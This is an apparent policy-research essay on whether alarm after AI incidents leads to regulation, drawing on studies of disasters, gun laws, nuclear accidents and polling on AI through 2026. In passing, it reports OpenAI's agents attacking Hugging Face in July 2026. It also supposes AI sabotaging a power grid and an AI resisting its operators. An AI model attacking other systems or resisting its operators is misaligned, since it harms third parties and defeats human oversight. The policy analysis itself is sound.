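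A hypothetical example shows how much habituation could matter. The first break-in causes 10 units of alarm, each repeat causes 30 percent less than the one before, and politicians act once the total reaches 40. Four break-ins would be enough without habituation, but with it the total would never exceed about 33, however many break-ins there were, so politicians would never act. If alarm is proportional to harm, the tenth break-in would have to be about 25 times as harmful as the first to cause the same alarm.

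For a different type of incident, alarm starts again at 10. Three break-ins and three cases of AI sabotaging a power grid would add up to about 44, enough to make politicians act. On these assumptions, the variety of incidents matters more than their number. The calculation generously assumes that alarm lasts from one incident to the next and that people who fear different things will support the same measure. The 30 percent figure does not come from the studies above, none of which followed people through a series of AI incidents.

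In these experiments, the researchers decide how to describe a near miss. After a real incident, the company will probably say that its safeguards worked, while campaigners say that they nearly failed. The public's reaction may depend on whom it trusts, and on whether independent investigators can publish the details before it loses interest.

Most participants also answer alone, whereas politicians decide in groups, and students in the smoke-filled room experiment that Yudkowsky cites were less likely to report the smoke when others were present. One politician may find a near miss reassuring while another finds it terrifying. The near-miss researchers write on PreventionWeb that it is still an open question which view would win in a group.

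Fading alarm may also be less of a problem in politics. A law stays in force until it is repealed, whereas a household has to renew its flood insurance every year and may stop once its fear fades. A few months of alarm could therefore be enough if supporters have a bill ready when the alarm begins. But officials would still have to enforce the law after the public loses interest, and they could come to accept violations one at a time, as NASA accepted damage to the seals.

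## What governments did after disasters and near misses

If a brief period of alarm is enough to pass a lasting law, past disasters should have led to many such laws. Some did, but governments have also often compensated the victims without doing much to reduce the danger.

### Focusing events and the issue-attention cycle

The political scientist Thomas Birkland set out the theory of focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event is sudden, harmful and fairly rare, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Normally, officials and lobbyists hear about a problem first and can decide how to present it. After a big oil spill, everyone sees the dead birds on the evening news, and policymakers listen to groups that have been losing the argument for years.

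Birkland compared what the US Congress discussed after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, it discussed preventing damage, because seismologists and engineers had long worked together and arrived with proposals. There was no comparable group of experts for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief. His theory therefore predicts that a disaster's effect on policy depends on who is ready to use it, as well as on how much harm it does.

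The economist Anthony Downs was more interested in how attention fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem is already bad and experts are worried, but the public has hardly noticed.
2. Some event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved quickly.
3. People realize what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
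4. They become discouraged or bored, and a newer problem takes over the headlines.
5. The problem gets little attention, but the agencies and programs set up in the second stage carry on.

Downs expected this cycle when a problem hurts only a minority, comes from arrangements that benefit many other people, and is not exciting enough to hold attention by itself. With hundreds of millions of people using chatbots every week, an AI incident that harms a few would meet the first two conditions. It might not meet the third, since an AI that resists its operators is more exciting than river pollution.

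Both theories imply that reformers have only a short time to act. Downs expects the public to lose enthusiasm once it learns how much a solution would cost. Birkland puts more weight on organized groups, so on his account a well-prepared lobby can get a law through while the public is still worried, unless well-prepared opponents stop it.

### Mass shootings and gun laws

American mass shootings are a good test of how governments respond to disasters because there are many of them and nobody can predict which state will have the next one. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws, covering all 50 states from 1990 to 2014, for *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020). They compared the change in a state's legislation after a shooting with the change in other states at the same time, to keep national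 trends from distorting the result. They counted only shootings that killed at least four people and were unrelated to gangs, drugs or other crime, and they left out most killings within families.

In the year after a mass shooting, legislators introduced about 15 percent more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by 2.3 percent. Mass shootings caused only 0.13 percent of gun deaths, but one death in a mass shooting prompted roughly as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun murders. That estimate is imprecise. News coverage may explain the difference. Each extra hour of gun stories on the evening news was associated with 13 percent more bills, but the deadliest shootings also get the most coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the death toll.

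Over the whole period, states passed about one gun law for every six bills. The number of laws rose by 9 percent after a shooting, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Luca and colleagues hired eight people to classify summaries of the laws by whether they loosened or tightened gun restrictions, without knowing the state, the year or the party in power. In states with Republican legislatures, a mass shooting more than doubled the number of laws that loosened restrictions. It had no significant effect on the number that tightened them, whichever party controlled the legislature. Legislators who loosened restrictions were also responding to the shootings, and many believed that armed teachers and guards would stop the next attacker.

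Florida both tightened and loosened its gun laws after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland in February 2018. Within a month, it raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21. The next year, it allowed classroom teachers to carry guns.

The finding about tightening is less certain than it sounds, because the classifiers disagreed about nearly half of the laws and only 37 percent could be used in this part of the analysis. Shootings that killed ten or more people did lead both parties to pass more restrictions, but this result rests on only 11 cases. The method also misses any shooting that changed laws across the whole country, because it compares states.

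Even so, gun-control groups got less from these events than the alarm might have led them to expect. Their organizations had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association, which opposed them. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that voters did react, with Republicans losing 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where a mass shooting took place. But one county is a small part of a state, and a legislator from elsewhere may have more to fear from gun owners.

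Poliquin, one of the researchers on the gun-law study, later told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expected supporters of gun control to be better informed and to have specific policies ready in future. The article also reports that more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

### Voters pay for relief and not for prevention

After a flood, a government can give money to the victims or build a flood wall. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied which kind of spending wins votes. They combined county-level data on federal spending and disaster damage with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties, such as wealth or flood risk, could not explain the results.

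Counties that received more relief gave more votes to the president's party. The researchers measured relief as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, which had a coefficient of 0.454. If relief in a county rises from $1 to $10 per person, the party therefore gains

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points.

By one estimate, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief spending. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and contingency plans, had no detectable effect on votes.

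Yet preparedness was a much better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage over the next four years and about $15 in total, after discounting future savings and allowing for flood walls to wear out. The four-year estimate is uncertain, and its margin of error runs from about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end is more than the dollar spent. They also note that this is an average for past projects and that the next project would probably save less.

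Politicians behaved as if they knew that voters would reward relief more than preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1. When disasters did more damage in a county, relief to that county rose, but preparedness spending there did not rise significantly.

Healy and Malhotra found more support for the explanation that voters reward money paid to them personally than for the explanation that flood walls take so long to show benefits that another president gets the credit. Relief won votes when it went to individuals but not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris. Voters ignored even projects that the government started and finished within one presidential term.

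Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor between 1970 and 2006. They found that voters punished officials for severe storm damage but responded far more strongly to what the officials did about it.

Voters don't see the harm prevented by testing AI systems before release, just as they don't see the damage prevented by a flood wall. If voters treat AI as they treat floods, a government may gain more support by compensating the victims of an AI-assisted fraud than by preventing the fraud. Compensation would be quick and popular, but it would not make the next system less dangerous.

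### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Nuclear accidents had much larger effects on policy. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, examined new reactor construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. (A version appeared in *Ecological Economics* in 2014.) She included three accidents, at Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. In simplified form, her model was

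log S = a + b · log S₋₁ + c · log E₋₁ + d₁L + d₂T + d₃C

S is the reactor capacity a country began building in a given year, S₋₁ is the capacity it began building the year before, and E₋₁ is its energy use the year before. L, T and C equal 1 in the years when the three accidents might still have had an effect and 0 otherwise.

The nuclear accident at Lucens did not reduce reactor construction. Three Mile Island had no worldwide effect (a coefficient of −0.02) but a large one in the United States. The estimate for Chernobyl was about 56 percent less new capacity (−0.82), or about 42 percent less (−0.54) when Csereklyei allowed for a general downward trend in construction.

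These percentages are rough, and the evidence that Chernobyl reduced construction is stronger than the evidence for how much. In at least half of the cases, a country started no reactors that year, so Csereklyei had to add one megawatt to every figure before taking logarithms. For each country, she also tried 30,504 combinations of durations for the three effects and kept the one that fitted best, which makes an effect easier to find.

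The effect lasted much longer in some countries than in others. It ended in China after nine years, in India after 13 and in South Korea after 19. In Germany, Belgium and Canada, it was still there when the data ended, 23 years after the accident. A 1987 referendum in Italy led to the closure of all its plants and a ban on new ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Sweden had voted after Three Mile Island to give up nuclear power by 2010, but it still has reactors.

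A disaster can look decisive when it hits an industry that is already in trouble, as nuclear power was. Construction starts on reactors had been falling worldwide since 1977, two years before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* likewise concludes that Chernobyl was only one reason for the decline.

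Chernobyl also gave the nuclear industry's rivals an opportunity. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), compares how members of the US Congress voted on nuclear bills with how much money they received from fossil-fuel companies. Members who received more of this money were no less likely than others to vote for nuclear power before the accident, but they were less likely to afterward, especially when the vote was close. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the miners' unions began to speak against nuclear power much more often, although they showed no similar interest in other questions of public safety.

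Makarin and colleagues found that growth in the number of working reactors across 34 countries slowed after Chernobyl, most of all in democracies. Reactors take years to build, so a fall in orders after the accident cannot explain a sudden drop in growth in 1986. Delays to plants already under construction could explain it, and an earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, reports such delays in democracies. Part of the slowdown may also have come from orders that companies cancelled in the 1970s.

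Some parts of the response to nuclear accidents fitted the danger better than others. After Chernobyl, engineers upgraded the remaining Soviet reactors of the same type, and governments promised to notify one another of accidents. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, safety requirements rose around the world, while national policies ranged from abandoning nuclear power to keeping it, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019). These safety measures dealt with the causes of the accidents.

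The slowdown in reactor construction was a less fitting response. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies built fewer new reactors and ran old ones past their planned retirement, and that the old ones had more accidents. Countries also burned more coal and gas. The researchers estimate that the resulting air pollution led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, though they warn against taking the figure literally. They could not estimate how many meltdowns the slowdown prevented, and counting those might change the balance.

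Smaller failures had already revealed the causes of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A valve like the one that stuck open at Three Mile Island had failed in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. Engineers asked for a warning to go to all similar plants, but their request got lost in the bureaucracy. Soviet engineers had known since 1983 that the control rods in reactors like Chernobyl's could briefly increase the power when lowered, but nobody had fixed the problem. The public never heard about either discovery, so neither caused public alarm.

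### Sputnik and the wrong kind of alarm

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 hurt nobody, but it led to rapid changes in American policy. Within ten months, Congress had created NASA, the civilian space agency. In September 1958 it passed an education law that provided loans for students and money for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. Congress also tripled the National Science Foundation's budget, from about $40 million in 1958 to more than $130 million in 1959.

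American officials had known that a Soviet launch was likely. A senior admiral dismissed the satellite as a lump of iron that almost anyone could have launched, but the public feared a nuclear attack.

Advocates had proposals ready before Sputnik. Supporters of federal money for schools had tried for years to get it through Congress, where opponents feared government control of education. After Sputnik, supporters presented the funding as national defense and put "defense" in the title of the law. Scientists who had long asked for a larger research budget could make the same argument.

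The response was a great success if judged by speed and money. But it was driven by the fear of falling behind, so it produced more rockets and missiles. Politicians soon warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. American intelligence later established that the United States had been ahead.

### Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

COVID-19 killed many millions of people and disrupted almost everyone's lives, so low salience cannot explain a weak response to the risk of another pandemic. The United States spent about $4.6 trillion on relief. In September 2021, the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and protective equipment for the next pandemic. Congress did not adopt the plan, though it would have cost only about 1.4 percent as much as the relief. This is consistent with Healy and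 Malhotra's finding that voters reward politicians for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness.

Money for poorer countries was also short. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated that these countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding to prepare. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up in 2022 for this purpose, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024. That is less than a tenth of one year's estimated need.

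New rules came slowly. In 2024, governments agreed to amend the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The World Health Assembly adopted a separate pandemic agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. Governments postponed the most disputed subject, which was how countries would share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines developed from them. In addition, 60 countries had to ratify the agreement before it could take effect.

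By then, the United States was moving in the opposite direction. In January 2025 it announced that it would leave the WHO, and in July it rejected the amended regulations. In August the government ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA vaccines had worked very well against COVID-19. Many Americans were still alarmed, but about the response to the pandemic, which they remembered mainly as a time when officials closed schools and made people wear masks.

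One American measure did deal with a possible cause. In May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for research that could make pathogens more dangerous. He believed the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, which many scientists doubt. His order shows how much a government's choice of measure can depend on whom it blames.

### Why some events changed policy

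Thalidomide is an unusually clear example of a near miss that led to a strong law. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, this sedative caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug. By then Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years investigating drug companies, mainly over their prices, and his bill to regulate them was in trouble. Newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, and three months later Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

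The new law only partly addressed what had caused the scare. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and existing safety rules had kept it off the American market. Kefauver got stricter testing because a bill on testing was already pending, but he lost most of the price measures he had wanted.

| Event | Binding measure | Months from event to measure | Work done beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide scandal, 1962 | US law on drug testing | 3 | A bill was already in the Senate |
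| Sputnik, 1957 | US education law | 11 | Years of campaigning for federal aid |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | US Oil Pollution Act | 17 | Congress had debated similar bills since the 1970s |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Italian referendum | 18 | An anti-nuclear movement, but no agreed measure |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Amended health regulations in force | 68 | Existing regulations, but no agreed changes |

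The months are counted from the first American newspaper reports for thalidomide and from the WHO's declaration of an emergency for COVID-19. The measures came sooner where more of the work had already been done, as Birkland's theory predicts. But all five cases led to action, so they cannot show how often prepared reformers fail. The timing may also depend on the type of measure, since an international rule needs agreement from far more governments than a national law does.

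An identifiable culprit also helps governments agree on a response. The *Exxon Valdez* had a named owner and a captain who had been drinking, and people could see its oil on Alaska's beaches. When legislators made shipping companies pay for spills, the public could understand why. After COVID-19, people blamed a laboratory, a market, their own government or the health experts, and each answer called for a different law. If the culprit is a foreign rival, as the Soviet Union was when it launched Sputnik in 1957, the obvious response is to overtake it, and governments may agree on that quickly.

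Prepared reformers can still lose if their opponents are stronger. In the American states, gun owners' organizations were large enough to get laws loosened after mass shootings. Nuclear companies fared worse because the rich fossil fuel industry gained from their troubles and environmental groups also opposed them. AI developers have money and powerful customers, and no industry as large as oil or coal would clearly profit from stopping them. Some companies might support rules that burden a competitor, but they would probably want their own systems exempted.

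### When an incident harms few people

The best statistical studies offer little evidence of how governments would respond to AI incidents that do no serious damage, because they exclude events of that kind by design. Luca and colleagues included only events with at least four deaths. The disaster records that Healy and Malhotra used began at $50,000 of damage, and Csereklyei included only serious nuclear accidents. These data therefore can't show whether near misses change policy.

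Yousaf comes closer to testing this question by also comparing successful mass shootings with failed ones. Republicans lost votes after successful shootings relative to failed ones, and the loss was similar to the one in his other comparison. If failed attacks had moved voters as much as successful ones, he would have found no difference. The public seems to respond much more to deaths than to learning that someone tried to cause them.

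Three Mile Island suggests that an event can frighten people without having victims if they already know what to fear. Those living within 16 kilometers received an average radiation dose of about 0.08 millisieverts, a small fraction of what people normally receive from natural sources in a year. But people already knew about nuclear bombs, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident at a nuclear plant, had opened about two weeks earlier. Films about rogue machines have been popular for decades, so a well-documented loss of control over an AI might frighten people in the same way, though a stolen password or a slightly dishonest chatbot probably would not.

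The authorities could also do more about nuclear plants than they can about AI. A reactor is huge, stays in one place and needs a license, and American regulators could hold up construction without waiting for Congress. Kelsey could likewise withhold approval of thalidomide when she had doubts about it. No American agency licenses AI models in this way, so much more would depend on a new law. Models are also easier to move out of a regulator's reach than reactors, because a company can copy one to a data center in a country with looser rules within hours.

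The other difference is how quickly the technology changes. The *Exxon Valdez* spill led to a strong law, the Oil Pollution Act, 17 months later, when oil tankers were much the same as before. An AI capability that doubles every four months would grow about 19-fold in that time. The act then gave shipping companies until 2015 to stop using single-hulled tankers in American waters.

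## What opinion polls show about alarm over AI

Politicians have more reason to pass laws on AI if voters are worried about it, and by autumn 2026 most Americans were. It is harder to tell whether they had become more or less worried as the technology grew familiar, because a small change in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. Pollsters can show a trend only by repeating a question in the same words to similar samples, and Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that such repeated questions about AI are rare.

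### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center, which recruits its survey panel at random, has one of the longest series of polls on attitudes to AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, 37 percent were more concerned. In late June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned and only 9 percent were more excited (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) that the 2021 question was slightly different. It referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples of what they do, but Pew treats the results as one trend.

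Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years. In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, Pew found 52 percent of all adults more concerned than excited, and by this measure overall concern has changed little since. But the share kept rising among adults under 30, from 31 percent in 2021 to 39 percent in 2024, according to Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Tynes's *Pew: Young Americans grow more wary of AI as job fears rise* (2026) reports that it then reached 47 percent in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026.

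Pew's question can also miss a change in how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would have given the same answer both times.

Two other polls found sharp rises in concern between 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac University asks by telephone whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, when 1,397 adults were polled, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). Gallup and Bentley University found that nearly 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in May 2026, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* adds that attitudes had improved for two years before that. Habituation would look like that improvement, but the improvement did not last.

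Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, so neither growing alarm nor habituation describes the whole country. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives.

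YouGov surveys people who sign up to take polls, and Roser left such polls out of his comparison. As an example of how wrong they can be, he cites one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its randomly selected panel the same question, only 3 percent agreed. A pollster that makes the same errors every time can still detect a change, though, and the 19-point rise among liberals is large.

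The parties are closer on Pew's broader question. In June 2026, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap that September, when 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If this gap keeps widening, alarm could grow nationally but do less to help pass laws that need votes from both parties.

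### Before and after the Hugging Face attack

Quinnipiac repeated its question about harm and good in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This time 53 percent expected more harm than good, compared with 55 percent in March, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and a change between two such polls is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is at least about 4.7 points. The polls therefore show no sign that the attack made people gloomier about AI in general.

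But Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, and a break-in at a software company does not affect most people's daily lives. Reuters and Ipsos asked about society. In their poll that ended on 20 September, 39 percent of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This was the highest figure since the series began in March, but a 3-point rise between samples of that size could be chance. Even if the rise was real, it would not show which event had worried people, because the August poll also came after the attack, and by late September people had also heard Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone.

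The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. The second survey ended on 19 July, just before the attack became a scandal and one day before OpenAI says it traced the attack to its agents. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the center's report, found that 42 percent of respondents in the first survey and 39 percent in the second expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, a change small enough to be chance. General opinion was flat before the attack, and Quinnipiac's polling suggests it stayed roughly flat afterward.

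Questions about AI's speed also give little evidence of whether opinion changed between February and October 2026. In February, 63 percent of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent said it was developing too fast in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, published on 8 October. Those figures suggest no change, but 16 percent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly all of AP-NORC's chose a speed. Among people with an opinion, Pew's figure was 75 percent, and comparing that with AP-NORC's 64 percent suggests a fall of about 11 points. AP-NORC's figure is also a single reading, and YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in May using a third wording.

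### Whether people who use AI worry less

Concern about AI has risen as more Americans use it, which suggests that familiarity has not made people less worried. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans using AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14 percent in April 2025 to 21 percent that November, while the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 percent. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share using AI to research topics rose from 37 to 51 percent in the same year that the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points.

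That doesn't prove that users became more worried, because the whole increase might have come from people who had never used AI. But by March 2026 those people were only 27 percent of Quinnipiac's sample. Even if all of them expected AI to do more harm than good, the other 28 points of the 55 percent must have come from people who had used it. So at least 38 percent of the people who had used AI thought it would do more harm than good.

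Annenberg compared people by how often they had used AI in the past month. Heavy users had used it many times or almost every day, and light users had used it a few times at most.

| June–July 2026 | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a negative impact on the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect a negative impact on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect a negative impact on privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
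| Expect a negative impact on children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Expect a positive impact on education | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Say the government has regulated AI too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users are much less negative about AI overall, but they are just as worried about jobs and privacy as people who never use it. The two groups differ most in the benefits they expect, including in medicine and education. In the earlier survey, 72 percent of heavy users and 31 percent of non-users expected AI to improve medical research. So heavy users seem to have found more to like about AI without losing many of their fears, which makes their milder overall view weaker evidence for habituation than it first appears. This fits the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, in which using generative AI improved people's opinion of it but also made them want more social protection.

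People who dislike AI may avoid it, in which case their opinion explains their use rather than the other way round. Changes between Annenberg's two surveys are consistent with this. The share of non-users rose from 16 to 21 percent, contrary to the usual trend. The share with a negative view of AI's impact rose from 46 to 54 percent among non-users and fell from 34 to 29 percent among heavy users, but barely changed overall. This would happen if some dissatisfied users became non-users. The second survey had only 253 non-users, however, so chance may explain part of the change.

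Even if using AI does change people's opinions, national opinion would shift only modestly. If a tenth of the population went from never using AI to using it heavily, and adopted the views of other heavy users, the national share expecting a negative impact would fall by 2.5 points, a drop that bad news about jobs could easily reverse.

People who use AI more may even be more concerned about the worst danger, human extinction. In an older YouGov poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. In a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI shared this concern, compared with 36 percent of all respondents, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Frequent users may be younger or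 more interested in technology, so using AI may not be what caused their concern. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop fearing AI once they know it well.

### Which dangers people worry about

Americans increasingly expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac found a steeper rise, from 56 to 70 percent in one year. But only 30 percent of employed people in the Quinnipiac poll worried that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent.

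People also see AI in general as worse for society than for themselves. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adults in the spring and found that 46 percent expected AI to have negative effects on society, but only 28 percent expected negative effects on their own lives. In an October Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 57 percent called AI bad for society, while 50 percent called it good for them personally. Both answers can be true, since a chatbot that helps one person write letters may put someone else out of work.

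In Annenberg's summer survey, 69 percent of people expected AI to harm privacy and data security, 61 percent expected harm to children's safety online, and 58 percent expected harm to jobs. The question about privacy and data security comes closest to measuring fear of hacking, but it also covers companies that collect too much information.

The biggest change in Annenberg's surveys concerned data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Opposition to building them nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months, and strong opposition from 31 to 44 percent. It rose by 15 points among Republicans and by 12 among heavy users of AI. Over the same months, people's view of AI's impact on the country did not change significantly, nor did the share who thought the government had regulated it too little. Data centers are large and noisy and may raise household electricity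 bills, so people don't need to understand AI to have an opinion about them. Stopping the construction of one would slow AI development a little but would not make any AI system safer.

People also worry about losing control of AI, though less than they worry about deliberate misuse. When Quinnipiac asked in September which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll of 2,051 adults that month, reports the same ranking. Even so, about eight in ten people in AP-NORC's poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, about as many as said the same about protecting workers.

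How many people say they fear extinction depends on how the pollster asks. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In the ABC, *Post* and Ipsos poll a few weeks later, only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. Both figures can be right, because a person who puts the chance at 2 percent may be very concerned about such a bad outcome without calling the risk high. Roser takes the 73 percent to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is reasonable, but the figure doesn't show that they think disaster is likely. The word "potentially" also makes it easier to agree. One participant in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly thought the wording of YouGov's question on the end of humanity probably biased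 the answers.

Despite their fears, most people do not want to stop AI altogether. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 percent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow it down. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Such standards would at least address dangerous systems directly, but Quinnipiac did not ask people whether they would accept higher prices or fewer jobs in exchange.

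### Polls outside the United States

Americans are about as worried about AI as people in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. The polling company Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each of the six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, and the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax reported the results in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). In each country, 45 to 51 percent thought AI was already advanced enough and wanted a pause in further development, while 31 to 40 percent wanted development to continue. Between 55 and 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and on average 12 percent thought this almost certain.

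This single poll can't show whether concern was rising in any of these countries. Coxon's warning, in the news only days before, may also have raised the numbers. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a rise in Britain, but it too followed a week of prominent warnings. Pollsters would have to repeat the questions in a quieter month to find out how much of the alarm lasted.

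### Concern and salience

A voter can tell a pollster that she is very concerned about AI and then choose a candidate because of food prices. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion compared AI with climate change. Over half of the young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed because of the climate, yet support for Europe's green parties had not surged. This fits Schubert's view that climate change lacks salience.

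The best way to measure salience is to ask people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. The figures above come from questions that mention AI, so they measure concern but give little indication of how often people think about AI unprompted. Annenberg gets slightly closer to measuring salience by asking how much people have heard about AI. The share answering "a great deal" or "a lot" was 45 percent in the spring and 43 percent in the summer, so AI was not getting noticeably more attention just before the Hugging Face scandal. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That suggests many people were paying attention by then, though people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news.

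The strongest evidence that voters consider AI important comes from the congressional elections of November 2026. When asked in one exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in how they had voted, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That is more than many experts would have expected a few years earlier.

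The 56 percent figure does not show that AI decided these people's votes, because a voter can call several issues major factors. If a pollster listed ten issues and the average voter called six of them crucial or major, the average issue would get 60 percent, slightly more than 56. The question also combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry about her electricity bill counted the same as one who feared extinction. Voters angry about their bills were probably common, since voters also approved dozens of local measures against data centers. The figure also doesn't show which candidates these people supported, and some may have wanted faster development.

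Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, judged that AI was not among the top three issues in the election, but was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash against the party in power. He gave no figures, but he considers AI extremely dangerous and wants Congress to act, so he had little reason to play down its importance to voters. His judgment is compatible with the exit poll, because an issue can matter to most voters and still rank fifth.

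The priority voters give an issue can change faster than their level of concern about it. In a conversation published by The Argument, the magazine's director of political data recalled that most Americans had opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but polls did not show how badly this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that AI would likewise need a crisis before it became a leading issue. If they are right, polls taken before a crisis can measure how many people are already worried, but not how many would change their vote afterward.

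## How governments and developers reacted to AI from 2023 to 2026

Alarm about AI has led to two waves of political activity. The first followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2026 governments and companies had undone much of what it produced. The second followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and was still growing in early December.

### The first wave and its reversal

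In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It called on developers to stop training AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major developer stopped. The heads of the leading companies did sign the one-sentence statement on extinction that May, which called for no specific action from them.

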